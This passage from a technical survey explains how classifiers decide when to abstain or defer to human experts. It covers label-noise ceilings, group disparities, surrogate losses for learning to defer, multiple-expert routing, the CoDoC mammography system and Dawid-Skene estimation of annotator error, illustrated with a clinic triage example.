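This problem is severe in practice because many datasets have fewer than five labels per case. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied GoEmotions, a collection of texts each labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people. With seven emotion categories, the raw vote shares imply that even a perfect system would disagree with a randomly drawn annotator 25.8% of the time. One correction for the small number of annotators raises that figure to 39.1%. A public classifier's error rate was 38.8%, which leaves 13 percentage points of room for improvement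 under the raw estimate and none under the corrected one.

Annotators' mistakes push the estimate in the opposite direction by creating disagreement about unambiguous texts. After allowing for both problems, Inoshita claims only that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is irreducible. A clinic with three labels per message could be just as unsure of the highest accuracy its own classifier can reach.

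### Why real systems fall short of the ideal

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure the gap between a classifier's actual accuracy at a given coverage and the ideal accuracy it would have if it ranked its cases in the best order. If a classifier is right on a fraction *a* of all cases, its ideal accuracy is 100% at any coverage up to *a*. Above that, some of its answers must be wrong, and its ideal accuracy is *a* divided by the coverage. For the five messages in the table, the gap is 33 percentage points at 60% coverage and zero at the other four coverage levels.

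Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources.

| Source of the gap | Example at the clinic | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Clinicians give different labels to the same message | Repeated labels, if the differences are slips |
| A limited model | The classifier counts alarming words and misses irony | A larger or better-trained model |
| Ranking error | The classifier is more confident in some mistakes than in some correct answers | Better confidence scores, for example from several models |
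| A small test set | The threshold rests on 50 messages | More test cases |
| Imperfect training or changed conditions | A classifier trained on adults' messages starts to receive teenagers' | Retraining or adapting the model |

They also give a formula that combines these sources into an upper limit on the gap. The term for a limited model is faulty as printed. With two categories coded 0 and 1, it is zero whenever the classifier answers 1, even if 0 is much more likely. The limit holds if that term instead measures how much less likely the classifier's answer is to be right than the best available answer.

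The scheme's ideal curve assumes that there is no label noise. In the example of 100 messages, scored against randomly drawn experts, a system with 92% accuracy should ideally reach 100% accuracy at 92% coverage. To do so, it would have to abstain on exactly the eight messages where the drawn expert will disagree with it, and nothing in the messages shows which eight those are. The best it can do is answer the 80 unanimous messages and 12 of the split ones, for an accuracy of 94.8%. The missing 5.2 points come from disagreement among the experts, so no model could recover them.

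Rabanser and Papernot tested the effect of label noise in three ways. On artificial data, accuracy at a given coverage fell as they made two classes of points overlap more. They also compared photographs that several people had labelled, taking the 10%, 25% and 50% with the most disagreement, and more disagreement went with lower accuracy. Finally, they gave a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test of general knowledge. Averaged over all coverages, the gap was 0.018 for the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 for the noisiest quarter.

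Only the artificial data isolate label noise. A photograph that people label differently may also be hard to classify for unrelated reasons. The MMLU questions have answer keys, and Rabanser and Papernot sorted them by how well people and language models agreed, so the noisiest quarter probably contains many questions that are difficult but not ambiguous. A larger version of Gemma reduced the gap over the full set of questions from 0.107 to 0.082, which would not have happened if label noise were the only cause of the gap.

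Their advice on label noise is also ambiguous. They call the noise irreducible but recommend repeated labels to reduce it, which can work only for noise caused by accidental labeling errors.

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the limits of the model's knowledge, and *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the process that produced the data (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, *Unequal Uncertainty*, 2025). More training data or a better model can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, which is close to what Stutz and colleagues call inherent uncertainty. Inoshita's floor, for example, applies to systems that see only the text, and someone who could hear the writer's voice might do better.

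A confidence score combines uncertainty from disputed labels with uncertainty from scarce training data. For example, two messages might each score 0.6 for "urgent". The first resembles thousands of messages in the training data, 60% of which clinicians labelled urgent. The second mixes two languages in a way that is rare in the training data, and a classifier trained on more such messages might give it 0.97. Chow's rule treats both messages alike because it uses only the largest probability.

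The distinction matters for what happens after the system abstains. Another clinician reading the same words in the first message would only add another opinion. A nurse who speaks both languages may find the second message easy, and collecting similar messages would make future abstentions unnecessary.

Training several classifiers from different starting points can help separate the two kinds. On the familiar message, all of them should give a score near 0.6. On the unfamiliar one, three might give a score near 1 and two a score near 0. The average is about 0.6 in both cases, but the wider spread suggests that the classifiers haven't learned to handle the unfamiliar message. This only partly solves the problem, because classifiers trained on the same data can make the same mistakes.

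Majority labels make disputed messages harder to identify. If the training data record every three-to-two vote for "urgent" as simply "urgent", a flexible enough classifier will learn to give such messages a score near 1. Its confidence then reflects how predictable the majority vote is, so a threshold on that confidence won't catch the messages that divided the panel.

### Whose cases go unanswered?

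Abstention can improve average accuracy while reducing it for particular groups, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They trained classifiers on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, and average accuracy rose on all five as they raised the confidence threshold for giving an answer. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-performing group, but from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On CelebA, a test of identifying hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

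Abstaining on low-confidence cases can make a classifier less accurate for a group of patients if many of its mistakes there are confident ones. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a classifier trained to detect the fluid may come to rely on the tube. It will then confidently clear patients who have fluid but no tube, including those whom nobody has yet diagnosed or treated. Suppose the classifier is right about 40 such patients and wrong about 60, and a higher confidence threshold makes it abstain on 20 of each. That leaves 20 right and 40 wrong, so its accuracy falls from 40% to 33%. Jones and colleagues proved more generally that, when a group's confidence scores follow a common symmetrical pattern, abstention helps the group if the classifier starts out right on more than half of its cases and hurts it otherwise.

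Training the classifier to minimise its loss on whichever group it handled worst allowed abstention to improve accuracy for every group. However, this method requires each training case to be labelled with its group.

Disputed labels can create a different inequality, even for a classifier without such faults. If clinicians split on 10% of messages from one group of patients and 30% from another, a system that abstains on every split message will answer 90% of the first group's messages and 70% of the second's. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that coverage is equal across groups at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group. That is hard to achieve when experts find some patients harder to judge than others. Equal coverage wouldn't guarantee equal accuracy either.

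Recent work on fair abstention tries to correct such inequalities. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) predicted whether Americans had high or low incomes. Ordinary abstention at a target coverage of 80% raised accuracy from 78% to 83%. But the share of high earners wrongly predicted to have low incomes fell only among white men and rose in other groups, and the gap between white men and Black women reached 40 percentage points.

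Their alternative, IFAC, also checks predictions for signs of discrimination. It looks for patterns in which a group gets worse predictions than other people with, say, the same age and occupation. It then compares each person who fits such a pattern with the ten most similar white men and the ten most similar people from other groups. If the white men did much better, IFAC treats the prediction as unfair. It reverses an unfair prediction if the classifier was not confident in it. Otherwise, it withholds the prediction and shows a reviewer the reasons. IFAC halved the largest difference between groups to 20 points, with an accuracy of 80%. Lenders and colleagues did not test whether reviewers make fairer decisions with the explanations.

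IFAC's comparisons also depend on the recorded labels. Income is a matter of fact, but if clinicians tend to take one group's distress less seriously, the clinic's message labels will contain the same bias. A system could then have equal error rates across groups and still underrate the danger to some patients. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also objects that such methods usually test fairness only for broad groups and can miss disparities within them.

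Sargeant and colleagues question whether the system should withhold its answer at all. They analyse hypothetical systems for credit and reoffending decisions under British law, and argue that a neutral-looking threshold for abstaining could amount to unlawful discrimination if it sends some groups to unaided human judgment more often than others. They prefer to show every prediction and attach a warning to the uncertain ones. At the clinic, the nurse could learn from such a warning that clinicians tend to disagree about messages like this one, which an abstention alone would not show. But the nurse would also see the system's answer, and people often accept a recommendation even when it is wrong. Sargeant and colleagues consider the warning legally safer but leave open whether it leads to better decisions.

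## How does a system learn when an expert will do better?

A system that defers to an expert has to estimate the expert's chance of error as well as its own. Passing a doubtful message to a nurse helps only if the nurse is more likely than the classifier to classify it correctly, and by enough to justify asking.

### The ideal rule

Suppose a wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, whether the system or the expert gives it, and asking the expert adds *c*. As before, p_max is the probability of the most likely category. Let *a* be the probability that the expert's answer matches the label.

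1. If the system answers, the expected cost is 1 − p_max, as in Chow's rule.
2. If the system defers, the expert is wrong with probability 1 − *a*, so the expected cost is 1 − *a* + *c*.
3. The system should defer when 1 − *a* + *c* is less than 1 − p_max, which is the same as *a* − *c* > p_max.

Mozannar and Sontag proved this rule for the case where asking the expert carries no penalty, and noted that a penalty is easy to add. For the clinic's message, p_max is 0.6. Suppose a nurse who telephones the patient matches the label on 75% of messages like this one, and the call carries a penalty of 0.1. Answering has an expected loss of 0.40, while deferring has an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35, so the system should defer. If the penalty were 0.2, deferring would have an expected loss of 0.45, and the system should answer.

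Low confidence alone therefore doesn't justify deferring. If the nurse matched the label on only 65% of such messages, the system should keep this one even with the cheaper call. Chow's rule is the special case in which deferring has the same expected cost for every message.

An expert who sees only what the classifier sees cannot do better than an ideal classifier. If 60% of messages with a certain wording are labeled "urgent", a classifier that always answers "urgent" for them is right 60% of the time. A nurse who reads only the messages and calls a random 60% of them urgent will match the label on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. To do better than 60%, the nurse needs information that the messages lack, such as the patient's tone of voice. Real classifiers are less accurate than the ideal one, so an expert can do better than them even without extra information.

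The value of *a* may also change during a shift. Mou and colleagues give it a time index and leave the rest of the rule unchanged, so the system might send a message to a nurse in the early morning but handle the same message itself at noon.

### From the rule to a trainable loss

Developers can't read *a* or p_max off their training data, because each case has only one label and one answer from the expert. It is also hard to train a network by directly minimising the number of mistakes the classifier and expert make together. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, each in whatever direction lowers the loss, but a small adjustment usually changes no decision. The number of mistakes then stays the same, so it gives no indication of which direction to adjust the network in. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar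 and colleagues, 2023) points out that minimising this number is NP-hard even in simple settings, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general.

Mozannar and Sontag replaced the number of mistakes with a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that small adjustments can lower. Their network scores each category and also scores "defer", as if it were one more category. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If *s* stands for a share, *y* for the label and *m* for the expert's answer, the loss on one training case is

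L = −log s_y − [m = y] × log s_defer

The term −log s_y is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it shrinks as the share of the labelled category grows. The bracket [m = y] equals 1 if the expert matched the label and 0 if not, so when the expert was wrong, the deferral term is zero and the network trains as an ordinary classifier. When the expert was right, training pushes up the shares of both the labelled category and "defer", which compete because the shares must add up to 1.

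A surrogate loss is *consistent* if minimising it, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function, gives the same decisions as minimising the number of mistakes. The proof for this loss is short. Averaged over many cases that look the same, the loss weights the log share of each category by that category's probability, and the log share of "defer" by *a*. A sum of this kind is lowest when the shares are proportional to their weights. The weights add up to 1 + *a*, so the best shares are

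s_k = p_k / (1 + a) for each category k, and s_defer = a / (1 + a)

All the shares have the same divisor, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when *a* is greater than p_max. For the clinic's message, where *a* is 0.75, the shares are 0.34 for "urgent", 0.23 for "not urgent" and 0.43 for "defer".

A simpler method trains one model to classify and another to predict when the expert will be right, then compares their confidence. This method is consistent too, but the classifier can't specialise in the cases where the expert is weak. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the problem with two groups of cases and a classifier that can draw only a straight boundary. If the expert handles the larger group perfectly, the classifier should concentrate on the smaller one, but a classifier trained on all the cases may fit neither group.

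They tested this on 200 artificial datasets, where their approach was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than the simpler method of comparing confidence. However, they used a modified loss that drops the classifier term wherever the expert is right, and this loss is not consistent. The original loss only matched the simpler method. It did better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the original loss reached 70.12% accuracy and the simpler method 62.33%.

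Consistency ensures little for a limited model, so Mozannar and Sontag define a second guarantee. If the model can represent a classifier and rejector that together make no mistakes, training should find such a pair. A loss based on 2018 work by Madras and others has this guarantee but is not consistent, and a model trained with it on CIFAR-10 learned never to defer. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Mozannar and Sontag's loss and its early successors are consistent but lack the second guarantee.

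A good loss does not make the combined system fair either. Mozannar and Sontag trained a classifier to detect hate speech and offensive language in tweets. Its false-positive rates for tweets in African-American English and for other tweets differed by 0.226. The gap was 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When they combined the classifier and the expert by comparing confidence, the gap rose to 0.449, and their own loss did not do significantly better.

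### Correcting the probability estimates

A clinic would want to know how likely the nurse is to be right, as well as whether to defer. In principle, the network's output gives this probability, *a*, because s_defer = *a* / (1 + *a*) rearranges to *a* = s_defer / (1 − s_defer). For the clinic's message, 0.43 / 0.57 gives back 0.75. But nothing in the training keeps s_defer from exceeding one half. If an overconfident network gives "defer" a share of 0.6, the estimated chance that the nurse is right is 1.5, which is not a valid probability.

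Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that estimates of the probability that an expert is right often exceed 1. They simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on half of CIFAR-10's classes and guessed on the others, and 39.4% of the estimates exceeded 1. After those estimates were capped at 1, the expert's estimated and actual accuracy still differed by an average of 7.58 percentage points.

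The remedy was a loss that treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question and adds another for whether the expert is right. The estimated probability that the expert is right now always lies between 0 and 1, the loss is still consistent, and the average gap fell to 3.01 points. The disadvantage is that the category probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

Cao and colleagues traced the fault to a different cause. Verma and Nalisnick had blamed softmax, but Cao and colleagues proved that any loss of this form has the same trouble if it treats "defer" exactly like a category. The categories compete for a total of 1, whereas the expert's accuracy is a separate number that can be high or low whatever the category probabilities are. Their loss applies softmax to the categories alone and estimates the expert's accuracy as

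a = exp(g_defer) / (exp(g_defer) + the sum of exp(g_k) over every category except the top one)

where *g* is a raw score. This fraction cannot exceed 1, and it is larger than p_max exactly when "defer" has the highest raw score, so the estimates always agree with the decision.

The three losses gave these results on a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech:

| Loss | System error | Coverage | Average gap in the expert's estimated accuracy |
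|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag | 8.65% | 70.2% | 3.95 points |
| Verma and Nalisnick | 9.64% | 77.2% | 1.73 points |
| Cao and colleagues | 8.06% | 82.0% | 1.53 points |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the original loss makes a system defer more often than it needs to. On these tweets, a system trained with their version deferred about 12 fewer cases in every hundred and still made slightly fewer errors.

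### Choosing among several experts

With several experts, the system calculates *a* − *c* for each one and compares the highest value with p_max. Suppose a nurse is right 75% of the time and has a consultation cost of 0.05, while a senior psychiatrist is right 85% of the time and has a consultation cost of 0.20. Their values are 0.70 and 0.65, so the message goes to the nurse. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) allows a separate penalty for mistakes and a separate consultation cost for each expert.

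The usual way to train such a system, which Liu and colleagues credit to Verma and others, gives the network one "defer" score per expert and adds a deferral term to the loss for every expert whose prediction matched the label. This loss is consistent, meaning that minimizing it leads, in theory, to the ideal rule for when to defer and to whom. Under that rule, adding an expert cannot hurt, because the system can always ignore them.

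*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding experts can make the system worse in practice. This happens because the formula for the best shares divides by 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. With one expert at 0.75, the shares for "urgent" and "not urgent" are 0.34 and 0.23. With eight such experts, they fall to 0.086 and 0.057. The ratio between them is the same, so a perfectly trained network would still choose "urgent". But a real network has to learn the difference from limited data, and the difference is now only a quarter as large.

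Liu and colleagues describe a related problem with a single expert. Adding a penalty for asking the expert to the loss gives a little credit to every category, right or wrong, which also makes the classifier distinguish less sharply between categories. The remedies for that problem do not work here, because experts enlarge the divisor even when asking them carries no penalty.

Their remedy, PiCCE, changes which experts count during training. For each case, it considers only the experts whose answers matched the label, and adds a deferral term only for the one the network currently scores highest. The divisor then becomes 1 plus the probability that at least one expert is right, so it never exceeds 2.

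They tested both approaches on four sets of images. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they simulated experts on animals, and for ImageNet, a much larger collection, they simulated experts on dogs. Each dog expert was right 85% or 88% of the time (the paper gives both figures) on five breeds of its own, 75% of the time on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. MiceBone contains microscope images of collagen fibres, and eight people labelled all of them. Chaoyang contains images of colon tissue that pathologists labelled. The table gives the system's error in per cent on the last three sets, with the fewest and the most experts.

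| Loss | ImageNet, 4 → 20 experts | MiceBone, 2 → 8 | Chaoyang, 2 → 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 42.7 → 48.0 | 15.2 → 16.7 | 1.3 → 3.4 |
| Softmax with PiCCE | 42.1 → 41.3 | 15.2 → 13.4 | 1.2 → 2.0 |
| One-vs-all | 45.8 → 66.6 | 14.9 → 16.7 | 1.5 → 2.5 |
| One-vs-all with PiCCE | 42.4 → 42.3 | 14.1 → 13.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 |

Without PiCCE, the error rose in every test. The worst case was the one-vs-all loss on ImageNet, where the system kept more than 80% of the images for a classifier that had become much weaker. MiceBone is the best evidence that this happens with real people. Chaoyang is weaker evidence because only two of its experts were real pathologists and the other six were simulated copies. Even with PiCCE, the error on Chaoyang rose from 1.2% to 2.0% under the softmax loss. It also rose slightly in some other tests with PiCCE, such as from 41.2% to 42.1% under the softmax loss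 when the simulated dog experts' breeds overlapped.

PiCCE's proof of consistency depends on a condition about how the experts' mistakes overlap. The best expert must raise the chance that someone in a group is right by more than any other expert would, whichever group they join. Suppose two psychiatrists who trained together are right 80% and 79% of the time, on nearly the same messages, while a nurse is right only 60% of the time but gets most of the messages that both psychiatrists get wrong. If the group already includes the second psychiatrist, adding the nurse raises the chance that someone is right by more than adding the first psychiatrist does, so the condition fails. The proof then doesn't guarantee that PiCCE will work in this clinic, though it still may, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

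### Experts who were absent from training

All these losses need each expert's answers on the training cases, which are expensive to collect. Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to use fewer answers on CIFAR-10. They used real people's answers to 5,000 images to train a model that predicts when a person will be wrong, then used its predictions to fill in the bracket [m = y] for 50,000 more images. This is possible because the loss depends only on whether the expert was right, not on which answer the expert gave. The resulting system was 96.29% accurate, while comparing confidence gave 95.09%.

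Staff turnover is a harder problem, because a system that has learned the previous nurse's habits may send messages to the wrong place when a new nurse joins the clinic. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) treats each expert as a random draw from a wider profession. The rule is unchanged except that *a* now depends on who is on duty as well as on the case.

To estimate *a* for a newcomer, the system needs a description of that person, which could be a list of facts such as years in practice and certifications. Tailor and colleagues mainly use a context set, a small number of cases that the newcomer has already answered and whose labels are on record. The network trains on many experts' context sets to learn to predict someone's accuracy from a few answers. One version gives more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new one. If the new nurse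 has done well on messages about medication but badly on messages from teenagers, the system can send the nurse the first kind and handle the second itself. This works only if newcomers resemble the experts seen in training. The prediction would be poor for a nurse with an unfamiliar pattern of mistakes.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction instead of training a deferral rule. Conformal prediction returns a set of plausible categories, built to contain the right one with a chosen frequency. If the set holds a single category, the system answers. If several remain, the case goes to the expert who was best at telling those categories apart on a short test. When training data were scarce, this approach matched or beat trained deferral rules while using up to 91.3% fewer expert labels. A new expert only has to take the test, but someone must already know the correct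 answers.

### CoDoC, a system trained on biopsies

CoDoC, the mammogram and X-ray system introduced earlier, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It is a good test of the ideal rule because its breast cancer labels came from biopsies and follow-up. The diagnostic AI could not be changed, so Dvijotham and colleagues could not use a joint loss like Mozannar and Sontag's. They trained only the rule for handing cases over to an expert.

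CoDoC uses past cases to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each of the AI's confidence scores, separately for women with and without cancer. The developers choose how much a missed cancer matters relative to a false alarm, and CoDoC defers to the clinicians at the scores where it estimates they do better under that weighting.

Cancers are rare, which makes the cut-offs hard to choose. The data used to fit the British version of CoDoC included 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers, so many different cut-offs would have looked equally good. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore smoothed the estimates by letting each case count towards nearby scores as well as its own. CoDoC still treats any two mammograms with the same score alike, even if a radiologist would find one easy and the other hard.

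The British results for deferral to two readers with arbitration were as follows. Sensitivity is the share of cancers detected.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

CoDoC beat the AI alone on both measures at either setting. Its advantage over the readers depends on the setting. When set to find more cancers, it raised false alarms from 3.9% to 4.9% of healthy women, about a quarter more. Dvijotham and colleagues count this as "non-inferior" because their margin allowed a rise of five percentage points. At the other setting, false alarms fell from 3.9% to 3.1%, a reduction of about a fifth, slightly less than the 25% reported in their summary.

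Results from the other tests were mixed. In one American dataset, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, but the test set contained only about 30 cancers. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three commercial AI products. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have helped much with two other products. Deferral works only if the classifier and the expert fail on different cases and the score shows which cases those are.

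All of these comparisons used readings that clinicians had already made, so they do not show how radiologists would behave if they received only the cases CoDoC passed on. Google DeepMind (2023) called the setting "hypothetical" in its announcement. Researchers have since applied the idea to other organs. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that stages scarring of the liver. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the AI was better at early scarring, and combining them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%.

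### Where the derivation uses the true label

CoDoC's developers had biopsies to tell them who was right. The clinic has only its panel's votes, and the label *y* enters at every stage:

| Stage | What it takes from the label |
|---|---|
| The classifier's best chance, p_max | How often each category is the label for cases like this one |
| The expert's chance, *a* | How often the expert matches the label |
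| The classifier term, −log s_y | Which category's share to raise |
| The deferral term, [m = y] | Whether to raise the share of "defer" |
| The choice among experts | Who matched the label most often and, in PiCCE, who matched it on this case |
| The forecast for a new expert | Which answers in the context set or test were right |
| CoDoC's comparison of AI and clinicians | Which past patients had the disease |
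| Testing | Which of the system's decisions count as errors |

A single vote can change both the label and whether the expert counts as correct. The panel called the clinic's message urgent by three votes to two. If the nurse answers "not urgent", the loss raises only the share of "urgent". If one of the three clinicians who voted "urgent" had voted the other way, the label would be "not urgent", the nurse would have been right, and the loss would raise the shares of "not urgent" and "defer", even though the message and the nurse's answer were the same.

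## Can deferral be learned from expert opinions alone?

The nurse in that example was not on the panel. A clinician on the panel has an advantage over the nurse, because the clinician's own vote helps decide the label.

Suppose each of five clinicians on a panel tosses a coin for every message instead of reading it, and the developers record the majority vote as the truth. A panel member matches the majority whenever at least two of the other four coins agree with their own. This happens in 11 of the 16 equally likely ways those four coins can fall, so each member appears to be right 69% of the time. A sixth clinician who also tosses a coin matches the majority 50% of the time.

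A deferral rule trained on these labels would treat the panel members as experts. No classifier can predict a coin flip with better than 50% accuracy. If asking a person carries a penalty of 0.1, a panel member scores 0.69 − 0.10 = 0.59 and the sixth clinician scores 0.40, so the system would send every message to a panel member. In testing, deferring would seem to raise accuracy by 19 percentage points. This illusory gain is larger with a panel of three, whose members match the label 75% of the time, and smaller with a panel of seven (66%).

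Clinicians who do read the messages get the same advantage. In the earlier example of a profession that splits 60 to 40, an outside clinician matches the majority of a panel of five 54% of the time, a classifier that always answers "urgent" matches it 68% of the time, and a member of the panel matches it 70% of the time. If there were no penalty for deferring, the system should defer to the panel member but not to the outside clinician, even though the two are interchangeable.

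Developers can remove this advantage by comparing each clinician only with the other four and leaving out cases where those four are evenly split. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin then scores 50%, whether or not they are on the panel. But the comparison still measures agreement with colleagues, who can make the same mistake as the clinician.

### Estimating the truth and the errors together

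A more ambitious approach treats the true label as one more unknown. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each expert's error rates from patient records when the true answer is unavailable. Each expert's error matrix gives the probability of each answer for each true category. The method alternates between estimating the error matrices from the current guesses about the true labels and updating those guesses from the matrices, as described in the documentation for Toloka's software version, *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*.

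Here is one round for three clinicians, A, B and C, who have labelled 14 messages as urgent (U) or not urgent (N).

| Votes of A, B, C | Messages | Starting probability of "urgent" | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| U U U | 4 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| U U N | 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| U N U | 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| N U N | 1 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| N N U | 2 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| N N N | 4 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

1. Start with the vote shares. A message with two votes for "urgent" counts as two thirds of an urgent message and one third of a non-urgent one. The 14 messages then contain 7 urgent ones in total.
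2. Estimate the error rates. A voted "urgent" on messages that contain 4 + 2 × 0.67 + 0.67 = 6 of those 7, so A's accuracy on urgent messages is 6/7, or 86%. The same sum gives 81% for B and 76% for C. The table is symmetrical, so their accuracies on non-urgent messages are the same.
3. Update the labels. An accuracy of 86% means odds of 6 to 1 that A's vote is right. The odds are 4.25 for B and 3.2 for C. Half the messages are urgent, so the odds start even. For the votes U U N, they become 6 × 4.25 / 3.2, or about 8 to 1, which is a probability of 0.89. For U N U, they become 6 × 3.2 / 4.25, or about 4.5 to 1, which is 0.82.

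Both patterns have two votes for "urgent", but the first is now stronger evidence for "urgent" because C, the dissenter, has the worst record. With larger differences in accuracy, one expert can outweigh two. A clinician who is right 95% of the time, with odds of 19 to 1, outweighs two who are each right 70% of the time, with combined odds of about 5.4 to 1.

With further rounds on this table, A's estimated accuracy approaches 100% and the final labels match A's votes. This happens only because A was never the only expert to vote a given way, which is weak evidence of accuracy over 14 messages.

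The method assumes that each message has one true category and that, given that category, the clinicians make their mistakes independently. Each clinician's error rates must also be the same for every message in a category, so that no message in it is harder than another. The clinicians must be right more often than wrong, because swapping the names of the two categories would fit the votes equally well. With two categories, there must be at least three clinicians, since the votes of two are not enough to determine all the error rates. If these assumptions hold and there are enough messages, the estimates approach the real error rates without any correct labels.

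Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a clinic. Suppose A, B and C trained together and learned to ignore veiled hints of suicide, while D and E recognise them. The five label 100 messages:

| Messages | Votes of A, B, C | Votes of D, E | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 open emergencies | urgent | urgent | urgent |
| 20 veiled emergencies | not urgent | urgent | urgent |
| 40 routine messages | not urgent | not urgent | not urgent |

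The veiled messages start with a 0.40 probability of being urgent, which falls to 0.07 after one round and below 0.001 after two. According to the final estimates, A, B and C are perfect, while D and E raise false alarms on a third of non-urgent messages. In fact, A, B and C miss a third of all emergencies. The model reaches the wrong answer because it assumes that clinicians make mistakes independently. Under that assumption, two people making the same 20 mistakes is more likely than three people making them. Adding more clinicians with the same training would only make the estimates more certain.

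A deferral system trained on these labels would send veiled messages to A, B or C, the clinicians who miss them.

### Keeping the experts apart

Merging the five votes into one label also hides the pattern that might have alerted someone to the problem. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) instead models each expert separately, then learns how much weight to give each one in a combined answer. The paper studies diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, using data in which several experts label each case but each expert labels only a small fraction of the cases. The weights can vary from case to case, so an expert who is good at one kind of image can count for more on that kind. The approach improved computer-aided diagnosis of the disease and did better than two earlier algorithms, one by Welinder and Perona and one by Mnih and Hinton.

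For deferral, the separate models may be more useful than the combined answer. A model of each clinician could predict that A will call a veiled message "not urgent" and that D will call it "urgent", and a clinic could then look into why they disagree. But learning the weights requires a reference answer to compare with the combined one. If that reference is again the general opinion of the experts, D and E will get low weights on the messages they judge best.

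### When the people who label also receive

A clinic with no labelled data might have its staff handle every message at first, train a classifier on their decisions, and then keep sending doubtful messages to the same staff. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, call this a closed pipeline. Their system combines the experts' answers into a final decision, giving each expert a weight that depends on the case. It then raises the weights of experts who agreed with that decision and lowers the others. This update would reward accuracy if it used true labels, but a closed pipeline uses the system's own decisions in their place.

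Keswani and colleagues proved that training a deferral system on the chosen expert's answers can preserve a bias indefinitely. Suppose three quarters of the experts toss a coin on cases from one group of people and are always right on the other group, while the remaining quarter do the reverse. If the system picks one expert at random for each case, it is right on 62.5% of the first group's cases and 87.5% of the second's. On average, training does not reduce this 25-point gap. The chosen expert's answer becomes the label, so the expert always agrees with it and gains weight, right or wrong. For the first group, the system picks coin-tossing experts more often, which exactly offsets the benefit of sometimes picking a reliable one.

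They address this by using prior information about who is likely to be good at what. A content moderation team could ask reviewers which dialects they write in, and a company screening job applicants could match applicants with employees in the same field. The moderation team could also label a small set of posts by hand and check which reviewers get them right. The system starts with weights based on this information and then trains as before.

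An expert who is always right will gain weight on average, even if the prior does not identify them as good, provided two conditions hold. The expert must start with at least about half of an equal share, so that the system sometimes consults them, and the accurate experts must together hold more than half of the starting weight. The second condition is demanding. In the example of the veiled messages, the clinic would have to give D and E more weight than A, B and C before it had any evidence that D and E were right.

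In the first test, points came in two colours. Each of two simulated experts was always right on one colour and right 20% of the time on the other. A weak prior, which gave the better expert a weight of 0.6 and the worse one 0.4, led to 92% accuracy in one run. Equal weights led to about 60%. A variant that gradually phases out the prior never exceeded about 75%.

The second test used 25,000 tweets labelled as offensive or not, with 40 simulated reviewers. Thirty were better at standard English and ten at African-American English, and each was 30 percentage points less accurate on the dialect they knew less well. The system took the majority decision of five reviewers. When the prior included only two good reviewers for each dialect, accuracy was 82%, compared with 79% for five reviewers chosen at random. On the dialect with lower accuracy, the figures were 72% and 66%.

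Keswani and colleagues say that this dialect was standard English, but they probably swapped the two dialects' names. Under their design, five random reviewers from that pool should be right on about 66% of tweets in African-American English and 88% of the others. They acknowledge that they have not tested the system with real experts, and they found no public dataset that would allow it.

### Consensus labels in place of true ones

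Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), at the University of Surrey and Monash University, tried to do without such a prior. *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans* presents LECOMH, a three-stage method that they trained on images that each had several labels and no agreed correct one.

1. A classifier trains on one randomly chosen label per image, with techniques that limit the damage from wrong labels.
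2. An existing method called CROWDLAB combines the people's labels with the classifier's predictions. It produces a consensus label and a quality score for each image, and LECOMH discards images that score 0.5 or less.
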